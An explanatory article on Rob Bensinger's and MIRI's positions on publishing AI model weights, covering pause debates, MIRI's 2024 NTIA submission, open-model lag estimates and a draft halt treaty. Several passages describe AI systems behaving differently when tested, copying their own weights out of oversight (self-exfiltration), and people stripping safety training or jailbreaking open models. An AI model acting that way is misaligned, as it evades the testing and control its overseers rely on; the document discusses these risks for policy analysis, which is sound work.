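# Rob Bensinger on releasing the weights of AI models

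## Who Rob Bensinger is and what releasing weights means

Rob Bensinger works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He argues that smarter-than-human AI, built with present methods, would probably kill everyone, and he wants governments to agree on an enforced international halt to building it. The release of model weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run an AI model, is a small part of his case. In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), he warned that people would have very little time to make such AI safe "before the technology proliferates". In June 2024, he wrote that AI developers need to make closure a top priority, meaning that they should keep their weights and methods to themselves. These statements concern the most advanced AI in general. They strongly suggest, but do not state, that he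 opposes publishing the weights of such systems.

Bensinger joined MIRI in 2013. According to MIRI's staff page, he helps explain the institute's research and strategy to outsiders and is interested in value theory and how philosophy relates to psychology. In a late 2025 job advertisement, MIRI described its work as mostly communications and technical governance research. Its best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

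Bensinger's job is to speak for MIRI, so his public writing does not always give his own opinion. On the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, he keeps a standing notice that his posts "reflect my own views, and not necessarily my employer's", unless he indicates otherwise. He adds that the two agree "about an awful lot". He wrote some posts on behalf of colleagues. One essay paraphrases Soares, largely from Soares's notes, and another broadcasts a point that Yudkowsky wanted to make. His signature is therefore good evidence of his own view only where he writes for himself. MIRI's formal submissions to governments are evidence of the institute's position, which he may not share in every detail.

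### Weights, and what changes when a developer releases them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very long series of simple arithmetic operations that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic. Developers start with random values and adjust them a little at a time, using enormous quantities of text and other data, until the outputs fit the data. Nobody chooses the final numbers by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from looking at them how the model will behave. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, is extremely expensive, but its weights are stored in ordinary files that cost almost nothing to copy.

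The developer of a closed model keeps those files and sells or grants access to the model, while anyone may download the files of an open-weight model. People often call open-weight models "open source", but that term is stricter. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard for software, requires the source in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. An analysis in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, found that Meta's Llama 3.2 fails this standard on several counts. Small changes to the licence would fix most of them. The harder problem is that Meta does not publish the training data, so outsiders can adjust the finished weights but cannot retrain the model from scratch. This distinction matters less for safety than for software licensing, since the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

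A user of a closed model sends text to the developer's servers and gets a reply. The developer can log the exchange, block dangerous requests, suspend the account or replace the model. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training that changes how a model behaves, but they do it on their own machines and under their own rules.

Someone who has the weights needs none of this permission. They can run the model on their own or rented hardware, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and can fine-tune it for any purpose, including removing the safety training. Developers teach models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, but the refusals come from the same weights as everything else the model does, and a modest amount of further training can undo them. Zvi Mowshowitz's AI news commentary *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) treats the ease of removing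 such restrictions as the basic reason advanced open-weight models are unsafe. Having the weights also lets a firm keep confidential data in its own building and lets researchers examine a model's internal workings directly, which is why a good deal of AI safety research uses open-weight models.

A developer that regrets a release can take the files off its own website, but it cannot delete the copies that other people have made and can upload again. MIRI's *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024), a submission to an agency of the US Department of Commerce, therefore called release irreversible. In the summer of 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down a model or cut off its customers in a crisis. As Mowshowitz pointed out, an open-weight model cannot have a kill switch, and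 the bill in effect exempts such models by covering only those that a company hosts.

People can learn to do more with a model's weights after release, even though the weights themselves do not change. Meta released the largest version of Llama 3 in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone with the files could cheaply fine-tune it on about a thousand worked examples to reason at length before answering, which was not possible when Meta released it. A developer deciding whether to release a model would therefore have to judge what it could do with techniques that do not yet exist, which tests on the day of release cannot measure.

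### Two reasons to withhold weights

Misuse is harm done by people who use a model as a tool. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post, lists hacking, child pornography, harassment and terrorism as examples. In the case of terrorism, the model would supply advice on bombs or biological weapons and a human would do the rest. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, which can happen without ill will from anyone.

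Misuse and misalignment can both be reasons to keep weights closed, but they lead to different policies. If the worry is misuse, a responsible developer can remove much of the danger by screening its customers, and it makes sense to ask whether a release would help attackers more than it helps defenders. If the worry is misalignment, screening customers does little, because a well-meaning user or the developer itself could set off a disaster. Keeping the weights closed then helps only indirectly, by limiting how many groups can run the system and build on it.

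Bensinger emphasizes misalignment. In a 2025 exchange with the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris about a critical review of the Yudkowsky and Soares book, Bensinger listed the parts of MIRI's view that its staff care about most. One was that a serious part of the risk is "rogue AI and not just misuse". Others were a possible halt and extensive monitoring of computing power. He did not mention open weights, but he ended the list with "etc.", so the omission may not mean much.

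### The argument of April 2023

Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) is the fullest short statement of why he fears misalignment. It grew out of a Twitter thread, and although MIRI hosts it on its website, he wrote it in the first person as a summary of his own reasons. Some people might already have called GPT-4, then the leading model, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), so he specified "STEM-level AGI", meaning AI with the general reasoning ability that lets humans do all of the hard sciences. His ten points reduce to four steps.

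He first claims that such an AI would far exceed human scientists immediately or very soon after its invention. He thinks humans are nowhere near the upper limit of scientific ability. They can hold only a few items in working memory and can barely multiply modest numbers in their heads, and their ancestors faced no evolutionary pressure to be good at physics. Engineers can optimise a system for science directly and give it more computing power. Training a model also takes far more computation than running it. As an example, he cites the board game Go, where programs went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best players in the world within about a year. He argues that any one of several advantages would be enough, whereas many things would have to line up for AI to stay at roughly human level long enough for society to adapt. One reader fairly objected in the comments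 that almost all of these reasons concern how intelligent machines could become, rather than how fast they would get there. The Go example does concern speed, but it is a single narrow case, and Bensinger himself presents it as unrepresentative.

Bensinger next considers a plan picked at random from all those that would achieve some hugely ambitious technical goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a working computer copy of a human brain). He claims that carrying out the plan would very probably kill everyone. A task that hard requires knowledge and technology that could also be used for many other dangerous things. The plan is also more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats, whatever the final goal. This endangers humans, because our bodies and food are usable matter and we might build a rival AI. AI safety researchers call this pattern instrumental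 convergence. Bensinger stresses that it does not depend on consciousness or malice. As he puts it, "The danger is in the cognitive work". He grants that some successful plans are harmless, but thinks they are a tiny minority.

The third step in Bensinger's argument is that developers cannot make sure an AI produces only the harmless plans. Current training rewards a model for behaviour that looks right, and a model can behave as though it has the intended goal without having it. Developers also have no safe way to train a model against the worst failures using real examples, such as cases in which it killed people. They cannot look inside a system that is designing new technology and confirm that it represents the goal they intended, or that it is thinking only about its task. Bensinger does not think that learning from human writing solves the problem, because a system can become very good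 at predicting people without resembling them, much as a weather model does not resemble a cloud. He adds that, in software engineering, robust versions of complex programs nearly always arrive long after fragile ones.

Finally, he wrote that neither the machine learning field nor the wider world was taking the problem seriously as of April 2023. Even many people who were somewhat worried wanted experimental proof of danger before acting, an approach he considers lethal when the experiment involves something smarter than the people running it. He thought AI of this kind might be five or fifteen years away, and said he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned it was 200 years off. He called the situation "extremely dire, but not hopeless", and noted that the risk could be high even if some of his claims were false.

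Bensinger does not discuss releasing weights in the essay. The closest he comes is a footnote quoting an earlier piece, which lists closure among the responses that most scientists find foreign. His argument still has fairly clear implications for weights. If the danger comes from the system's own planning, it exists no matter who holds the system, so a careful company with a closed model faces the same problem as a stranger who has downloaded an open one. Closure can limit how many people are able to run or modify such a model and preserve the option of switching it off, but it cannot make the model safe. The argument applies only above a certain level of ability, so it gives no direct reason to fear the release of a weak model unless the release helps others build a strong one.

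The most serious objection in the comments is to the third step, and came from Quintin Pope, an AI researcher replying to the Twitter draft. Bensinger had compared the products of machine learning to randomly sampled plans. Pope answered that this misdescribes stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. He argued that the procedure is much more likely to produce some kinds of high-scoring network than others, and that the training data affect which kinds, so a network trained on human data should come to think in partly human ways. He also noted that humans came from a search process, evolution, yet their plans do not look randomly sampled.

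Bensinger copied this criticism into the comments and noted that he had not replied to it. He had partly answered it in a footnote to the essay, where he conceded that neither random plans nor human plans are a good approximation of what machine learning produces. Pope then commented that people's brains also differ, yet this does not make them all enemies. Another commenter granted some of this and suggested that Bensinger make the more modest claim that human plans reflect human biology and culture, which artificial networks lack, and that the resulting difference is much larger than that between any two people. The same commenter put the burden of proof on anyone who expects things to go well.

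If Pope is right that training on human data gives a model roughly human aims, then the main danger in releasing its weights is misuse by the people who download them, and the case for keeping them closed rests largely on that danger. Bensinger's argument depends on AI aims remaining far from human ones in systems that can do original science across every field. Neither had such a system to examine in 2023.

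## Bensinger's own case for a long pause and for closure

### The reply to David Manheim

In September 2023, the Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on pausing AI. (Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good.) David Manheim, a researcher on catastrophic risks, wrote that the world needed a multilateral agreement on large training runs. But he saw no concrete proposal he could support, because nobody had clear criteria, the backing of the necessary parties or a way to monitor compliance. Bensinger replied almost line by line. Soares gave him feedback on the draft, but Bensinger wrote in the first person and set out his own views.

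Bensinger starts from the premise that researchers have little idea how to make smarter-than-human AI reliable or safe, for reasons he had given in his April essay. Once such a system exists, they will have very little time to find out, because the technology will spread and, he expects, cause human extinction. A careful developer that got there first might avoid destroying the world with its own system, but it would still have to stop everyone else from doing so, and it could not safely use its AI for that without knowing how to control it. Bensinger concludes that this developer would have helped no more than if it had shut down. In his view, everyone therefore has to be stopped, which requires governments. In the comments, he said that a workable path was a global pause lasting several decades, which governments would impose and enforce.

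The reply gives no estimate of how fast the technology would spread. For weaker systems, *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reported an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed ones in cybersecurity during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the analysis is the institute's. The finding supports Bensinger's expectation of a short interval, although it covers only one skill and provides little evidence of how quickly others could copy a system that outdid human scientists.

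Bensinger would accept much less than a global halt as a start. He thought a voluntary moratorium was obviously good, and that if the leading companies suspended work, they might gain years to negotiate an enforced one. Manheim had called a promise by a single company or country "not credible" without assurances. Bensinger disagreed, citing Asilomar, the 1975 conference where biologists agreed to restrict their genetic engineering research. A concrete statement from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, could make him 75% confident that it had stopped, though probably not 95%. But he thought someone would carry on in secret if they could, so relying on promises alone would eventually be fatal.

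Any halt needs a rule for which systems are forbidden, and the usual proposal is a limit on the computation used in training. Manheim assumed that a ban would cover only systems more dangerous than those that already existed. Bensinger doubted that anyone could set the limit so precisely. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same amount of computation, so a limit that is very probably safe now may not be safe later. He therefore wanted to keep open the option of later banning systems of GPT-4's scale.

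He also mentioned that some staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, had argued for withdrawing GPT-4. They worried that nobody yet knew what it could do with better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks), or what dangerous insights people might gain from understanding its internal workings. Bensinger thought a well-run world would seriously consider this, but he did not think it important enough to focus on. OpenAI could have withdrawn GPT-4 because it had kept the weights. If it had published them, anyone could have kept experimenting with the scaffolding and the internals. Bensinger does not make this comparison, and his choice not to focus on a withdrawal suggests that models of that level were not his main worry in 2023.

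### Whether a pause that expires makes things worse

In the comments, Manheim objected to a pause with an end date, though not to an indefinite moratorium under a global regime. He argued that companies expecting to resume in six months would keep building data centres, preparing data and improving algorithms, then combine everything in a much larger model. AI researchers call this stored-up progress an overhang. Manheim feared that the sudden jump would leave society and safety researchers less able to respond than steady progress would.

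Bensinger answered that if smarter-than-human AI is only three years away, nobody will solve alignment in time on either path, so it hardly matters how smooth the path is. He was willing to make a hopeless plan slightly more hopeless if this made a decades-long halt more likely. Even a two-year pause that delayed progress by only six months would give governments six more months to step in, and it might set a precedent for longer pauses.

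Manheim replied that this made sense only for someone almost certain of disaster. Others might reasonably prefer a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of ordinary progress to a 10% chance after a two-year pause and a further 18 months. He also doubted that a first pause would lead to a second. Governments would want new evidence of danger before doing anything stronger, but a pause slows the progress that would produce that evidence. The evidence might then come as a sudden leap in ability after the pause expired, and governments without a plan ready usually take years to react.

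The exchange ends without an answer from Bensinger. His position holds up if the chance of success without a long halt is close to zero, as he believes. For anyone who puts it much higher, Manheim's objection is a good reason to prefer an agreement that stays in force until governments decide to lift it, which both men said they would prefer anyway.

### The reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. He argued that AI might be able to do the work of AI researchers by 2027, that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would follow within a few years at most, and that the United States had to build it before China. Bensinger posted a response on 6 June, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *The Leopold Model Analysis and Reactions* (2024).

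Bensinger began by agreeing with Aschenbrenner that superintelligence looked 5 or 15 years off rather than 50 or more, and that it could kill everyone. He also agreed that current developers were "fundamentally unserious about the core risks" and had to "make IP security and closure a top priority". IP (intellectual property) here means the companies' models and methods. Bensinger did not define closure, but he was endorsing Aschenbrenner's point, so Aschenbrenner's own proposal is the best guide to what he meant.

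*Lock Down the Labs* (2024), the series' essay on secrecy, names two things to protect. One is the weights, since a thief who copies them gets the benefit of all the money and work that went into the model. Aschenbrenner most feared the theft of a model able to do AI research, because China could run many copies to automate its own research and wipe out the American lead. The other is what he calls algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer train a better model with the same hardware. He estimated that these could be worth 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He thought they needed protection sooner, because stealing GPT-4's weights would not have helped China much, while the companies were already working out the methods for AGI and their employees were talking about them at parties in San Francisco.

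Methods are also harder to keep secret than weights. RAND, an American research organisation, notes in a report on protecting such methods that a company can keep its weights in one secure place, but its insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and the minds of its staff. Closure in this sense therefore affects what researchers publish, whom they talk to and where they work next, and a company could fall well short of it even if it released no weights.

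Other remarks by Bensinger fit this broad meaning, and he evidently thinks that people working on safety should also be careful about what they publish. He told Manheim that successful alignment research would probably produce some insights that also make AI more capable, so safety researchers should not be permanently exempt. In 2026, he wrote that MIRI had been obsessed for more than 20 years with avoiding messages that might bring advanced AI closer, and that this had constrained everything he had written in 13 years there.

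Bensinger and Aschenbrenner want secrecy for different purposes. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect an American lead of a year or two, so that developers would have time to make superintelligence safe. He thought that with a lead of only a month or two, they would have to race and skip the precautions. He considered alignment difficult but expected ordinary engineering to solve it, given enough time. Bensinger thought controllable superintelligence was a far more speculative idea than superintelligence. He compared the technology to a doomsday device that would destroy everyone, including whoever built it, and on that view a year's lead is worth very little.

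Bensinger wanted the US government to lead an international alliance that would prohibit smarter-than-human AI until the technical situation was radically different. In case some governments were not yet persuaded, he proposed a "sane first step" of restricting frontier development to a small number of computing clusters and monitoring them all under the same rules, with no exceptions for any government. This step was meant to make an international shutdown possible later.

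Aschenbrenner thought any such agreement with China would be unstable because either side could easily break it. Mowshowitz agreed with Bensinger that Aschenbrenner had badly understated the difficulty of alignment. He was more hopeful than Aschenbrenner about cooperation, but pointed out that both plans might be impractical, in which case "we probably all die".

Bensinger's colleagues accepted his reply as close to MIRI's own view. *Situational Awareness Summarized*, whose author had just joined MIRI, called it representative of the typical MIRI take. MIRI's newsletter that June described it as a proposal for an American-led alliance to halt progress, and did not mention closure. That seems a fair reading of his priorities, since he spent most of the post on the halt and only half a sentence on closure.

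### From closure to open weights

Neither reply discusses whether developers should be free to publish weights. Inferring an answer from them takes extra steps of reasoning, some more reliable than others.

Publishing weights presumably counts as proliferation. Bensinger does not say how he expects the technology to spread. It could happen through theft, staff changing jobs or others making the same discoveries, but publication would be the quickest route. Someone who feared the other routes would seem to have little reason to make an exception for publication, at least for a smarter-than-human system.

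More importantly, released weights make a halt harder to enforce. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about crime, noting that open weights make gatekeeping impossible. Applied to a halt, the reasoning would be that inspectors can look for the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model, but running or fine-tuning a finished one takes far fewer. The problem is worse given Bensinger's point about GPT-4's scale, because a published model might become dangerous only later, when no government could recall it. People could also keep improving published models during a pause, which would add to the overhang that worried Manheim.

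How much this matters depends on how far old weights can substitute for new training. A halt is mainly meant to stop large training runs, which need many chips even when older weights are public. Bensinger's first step relies on controlling chips. He wrote that, before any decision to shut down, people might still rent chips in the monitored clusters and "freely set up a local instance of a free model and fine-tune it". "Free" may refer to price or permission, but a local copy requires the weights, so he almost certainly meant open-weight models.

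This is the closest he comes to the subject in either reply, and he is surprisingly relaxed about it. He was describing something that might be tolerable for a while, not recommending a permanent policy. Even so, the remark counts against reading "closure" as a call to ban all open-weight models. He may have wanted companies to keep only their most advanced systems closed, or thought that controlling the chips would make controlling the weights less urgent. He did not address the fact that people can copy published weights to hardware outside the clusters, so monitoring works only if the clusters contain nearly all the chips that could be used to do something dangerous with them.

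A case against releasing today's models also needs the premise that their release helps someone build a dangerous system sooner. The forum question *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* challenged this premise because neither Meta's Llama nor Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, seemed to reveal any especially interesting idea. One person who answered agreed, but added that such releases might still attract more investment to the field. The objection is reasonable for those particular models, but it has less force for a developer that is ahead of its rivals and has methods they lack, which is the kind of developer Bensinger and Aschenbrenner were discussing.

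There is also a tension within Bensinger's position. Manheim worried that a unilateral halt would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. Bensinger replied that, "to a first approximation", this did not matter, since the future looked no better if the most responsible ones built AGI first. But a common argument against open weights is that they give powerful systems to less responsible people, and that argument fails if it makes no difference who has them.

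The two views can be reconciled, because his concern about proliferation is mostly about how many groups get dangerous systems and how soon. If a careful company builds a dangerous system and decides not to use it, how long everyone stays alive depends on how soon someone else gets a similar one. Closed weights could lengthen that time, and they would leave fewer groups for a halt to restrain. This holds even if the company can't be trusted to go on to develop AI safely. But if the first system kills everyone as soon as its developer runs it, keeping the weights closed achieves nothing. So his argument for closure is strongest when the first developer is cautious, even though he thinks caution does little to improve the final outcome.

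### Closed companies

Bensinger does not approve of Anthropic or OpenAI, even though both keep the weights of their best models private. In 2026, after he had said he was only about 55% confident that effective altruists' overall effect was positive, someone asked him what harm they had done on AI risk. He criticised Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with the movement, for backing OpenAI, a bet he considers a disaster. He also criticised the movement for supplying Anthropic with staff and support.

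Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thought this was both false and unhelpful. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had publicly put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Amodei had also wished for another five or ten years before AGI, but doubted that the United States could get an enforceable agreement with its adversaries. Alexander argued that if MIRI had got its way, safety-minded people would have stayed out of AI companies, and the race would now be between xAI, Meta and OpenAI, with hardly any serious safety work. He thought the couple of years gained would have been worthless, because public alarm about AI would have arrived that much later.

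Bensinger replied that Amodei had given his figure only when an interviewer asked, and that Anthropic had never put a plain warning where ordinary people would see it. He accused the company of lying to the public about whether its safety policy was binding, and to investors when it said it would not speed up AI progress. He also objected to its work on AI that can improve itself, which he thought might use up years of the remaining time. He wants companies to keep their methods secret but be much more open about the danger. A company that keeps its weights private while racing ahead does only a small part of what he asks.

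He was also unimpressed by the argument that Anthropic is at least better than its rivals. He wrote that it "may or may not be slightly better than OpenAI", and that the same was true of OpenAI compared with DeepMind. Years earlier, people had told MIRI that it was crucial to support OpenAI because Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was untrustworthy. Bensinger thought the funders had repeatedly mistaken a slightly better company for one good enough to succeed. He had made a similar point to Manheim in 2023 about responsible and irresponsible developers.

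After Buck Shlegeris objected that Bensinger had misdescribed what Open Philanthropy's staff believed, Bensinger apologised for wording that seemed to condemn all of them and said that many had very reasonable views. He did not withdraw his criticism of Anthropic. His reply to Alexander does not address the argument that extra years would be worthless, but he had accepted part of that argument in 2023, when he wrote that a few years of delay would be decisive only if the world used them to put a pause in place.

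Bensinger had written that governments readily ban things and have often cooperated to ban technologies much less dangerous than superintelligence. Alexander's strongest point was his doubt that any ban had ever stopped something as valuable and as far advanced as AI. A commenter on the 2023 reply had similarly asked whether anyone in the last 150 years had successfully paused a technology even 1% as useful as nuclear weapons. Bensinger conceded that his claim was too glib if people took it to mean that a ban would be easy, and he now described a ban as "hard but maybe doable".

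In June 2026, Anthropic came out in favour of the world being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), a newsletter that Bensinger co-signed, called this an excellent time for readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

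## What MIRI has told governments about open weights

Bensinger's own writing only hints at what governments should do about open weights, but his employer, MIRI, stated its position directly in a ten-page letter dated 27 March 2024 (MIRI, 2024). The letter was sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that had asked the public about the risks and benefits of making weights widely available. It has no named author, so it is evidence of MIRI's position rather than Bensinger's.

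### A test for releasing weights

To set a precedent for future, more capable systems, MIRI proposed that developers should release a model's weights only if they can be confident that doing so will not cause significant harm. MIRI did not say how confident developers must be or how much harm is significant, so the rule's strictness depends on what evidence could satisfy it.

For misuse, a developer could in principle collect that evidence. Human testers, some from outside the company, would try to get the model's help with dangerous tasks such as developing a biological weapon, using every feasible technique to improve its performance. If they had good reason to think they had drawn out everything the model could do, and it still gave no meaningful help, the developer might consider it safe to release.

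MIRI knew of no adequate way to test for harm that a model might cause on its own. A capable model may realise that it is being tested and behave differently, and MIRI thought Anthropic's newly released Claude 3 Opus had already given a striking early example. Researchers would have to understand a model's internal workings well enough to show that it lacked an ability it would need to cause the harm, such as finding security flaws in software. Nobody could do this in 2024, and anyone with the weights might be able to add the missing ability by fine-tuning. MIRI's test therefore amounted to a ban on releasing the weights of powerful autonomous systems until the science improved.

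Some of MIRI's reasons were familiar: people can easily undo safety training, nobody can monitor a model running on a private machine, and release is permanent. These matter more because developers do not know what their models can do. They cannot reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called predicting them a "fun guessing game". Tests after training cannot rule out abilities that nobody has yet found a way to bring out. Publishing the weights lets more people experiment with the model, which makes it more likely that someone will discover such abilities.

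MIRI also argued from the safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, which called for stronger security and safeguards as models became more dangerous. Publishing the weights would remove the security and let anyone undo the safeguards, so a company following such a policy could not publish a sufficiently powerful model. The argument is persuasive for companies with such a policy, but it gives others no reason to adopt one.

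### Misuse now, loss of control later

MIRI thought the models of early 2024 probably posed no catastrophic risk, but only because they were not capable enough. It thought the most serious near-term danger was that people would use AI to design a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure. A model could help them more than a search engine because it can combine information and explain it at the user's level.

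Its later worry was loss of human control, particularly through self-exfiltration, in which an AI system copies its own weights to a place where nobody can monitor or secure it. MIRI thought major developers might eventually learn to prevent this, but smaller or less careful organisations with the same weights would be less likely to take the precautions. Here MIRI gave more importance to who holds a dangerous system than Bensinger did in his reply to Manheim. The difference may be only one of emphasis, but it is a reason not to treat the letter as a statement of his views.

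MIRI conceded that closed weights are worse for safety in one respect, because fewer outside researchers can study the models, and it considered this an important argument for making current models more open. For future models, it suggested that the government pay for limited access to their internals, for example through the National AI Research Resource, a federal programme that supplies researchers with computing power. Researchers could then study a powerful model without anyone publishing its weights. But they would need permission, and MIRI did not estimate how much useful work this would prevent.

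The worry about misuse has become more concrete since then. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that can build complete software attacks by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the comparison. But *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the independent research group Epoch AI, includes a similar result. The same model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

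A model that can do this would fail MIRI's misuse test, even though defenders can use it too, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Neither result shows that a catastrophe is likely. But MIRI's concession was about the models of 2024, and extending it to this one would be a mistake.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

MIRI told the NTIA that open-weight models comparable to what were then the best closed models might be available by early 2026. It based this estimate on a single pair of models. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and 21 months later the French company Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model that seemed about as capable. MIRI rounded the gap to two years and acknowledged that the inference was naive.

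Open models caught up much sooner than MIRI forecast. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long before each major open-weight release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a combined index of tests. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when Meta released it in July 2024. That suggests open models caught up with the closed models of March 2024 about four months after MIRI's letter. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI and chip industries, uses different tests and finds that the open model DeepSeek V3 matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, which was still more than a year earlier than MIRI expected.

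By Raschka's measure, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The lag is longer in hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put it at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

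These figures may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 sets of tests and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that public questions can end up in training data. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Still, none of the estimates is close to two years.

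A short lag between closed and open-weight models strengthens MIRI's warning that dangerous abilities will become public, but it also means that one company gains little time by keeping its own weights closed. Anthropic used such an interval in 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. But an open-weight model with similar abilities took only about five months to appear. Governments would have to restrict other developers too in order to gain more time than that.

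### Why a fixed limit on computation weakens

The NTIA also asked whether the amount of computation used in training was a good basis for regulation. A 2023 executive order by President Biden had required developers to give the government information about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. MIRI considered this cutoff adequate for the time being, but warned that the computation needed to train an equally capable model halves about every eight months as methods improve.

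Suppose a model needs 10^26 operations today. Halving the computation needed every eight months for three years would reduce it by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 22.6. An equally capable model would then need about 4.4 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the legal cutoff. The law would cover only the first model, although both could do the same things.

Progress may be faster than this. MIRI took its figure from a 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated that the computation needed falls about sixfold a year. They modelled a capability score as C = k log F + b, where F is the computation used in training, k is how much extra computation helps, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable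 models. The computation needed therefore falls each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

The table shows how much the rate matters. The last column gives the time until a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^24, the limit MIRI's researchers later proposed for a halt.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Operations needed after three years | Time to fall to 10^24 |
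|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 4.4 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 years |
| Fiftyfold | 8 × 10^20 | 1.2 years |

Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, which is too wide to rely on the middle figure alone. They distrust the result for one of the three Llama families, which showed a much higher rate than the other two. Without it, the estimate would be fourfold or fivefold a year, which is still faster than MIRI assumed.

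MIRI therefore wanted a regulator with the power and the duty to change the cutoff quickly, based on forecasts. Even this would fail if a sudden discovery made training much cheaper, so MIRI would have preferred to measure a model's dangerous capabilities, if there were a reliable way to do so.

The same arithmetic supports Bensinger's doubt that a fixed limit on training would stay safe during a halt, at least if research continues. Governments can lower the limit, but they then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Cheaper training also lets more organisations build models good enough to be worth restricting and then publish the weights, so a promise by today's leading companies to keep their own weights secret would matter less each year.

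### The draft agreement of 2025

MIRI's researchers tried to deal with this in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. All four authors belong to MIRI's technical governance team. They thank Bensinger and others for feedback, but note that these people do not necessarily endorse the proposal.

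The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller ones would need none. Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The head of the coalition's technical body could change the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This is close to the flexible regulator that MIRI asked for in 2024.

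Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025, and many of these would be available to download. The agreement would ban any further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 operations, rather than try to recall the models. People could still run the old models and make small changes to them. Removing a model's safety training usually takes far less computation than the limits allow, so the agreement would do little about the misuse of weights already released.

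The limit on further training would also be hard to enforce. By the paper's figures, 16 chips would need about two years for a banned training run from scratch. At the same speed, they would reach the limit for further training in about ten weeks. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break that rule fairly quickly, at least with a model small enough to train on those chips.

The draft is much stricter about research. It would prohibit work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and governments could not allow anyone to publish, teach or fund it. This fits Bensinger's call for closure, which covered methods as well as weights. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" but argue that a halt would fail without them. They estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls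 threefold a year, so without the restrictions inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers.

They cite American controls on nuclear information as a precedent, but the precedent is weak on free speech. In 1979, the US government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether such controls were constitutional. They also admit that AI methods are already widely known.

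The approach depends on starting before anyone publishes a model that is dangerous merely to run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research. If a future model could, they write, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. That would be difficult with a closed model and much harder with one that people had already downloaded. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so governments would have little time to act after the first such closed model appeared.

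### One developer's case for staged release

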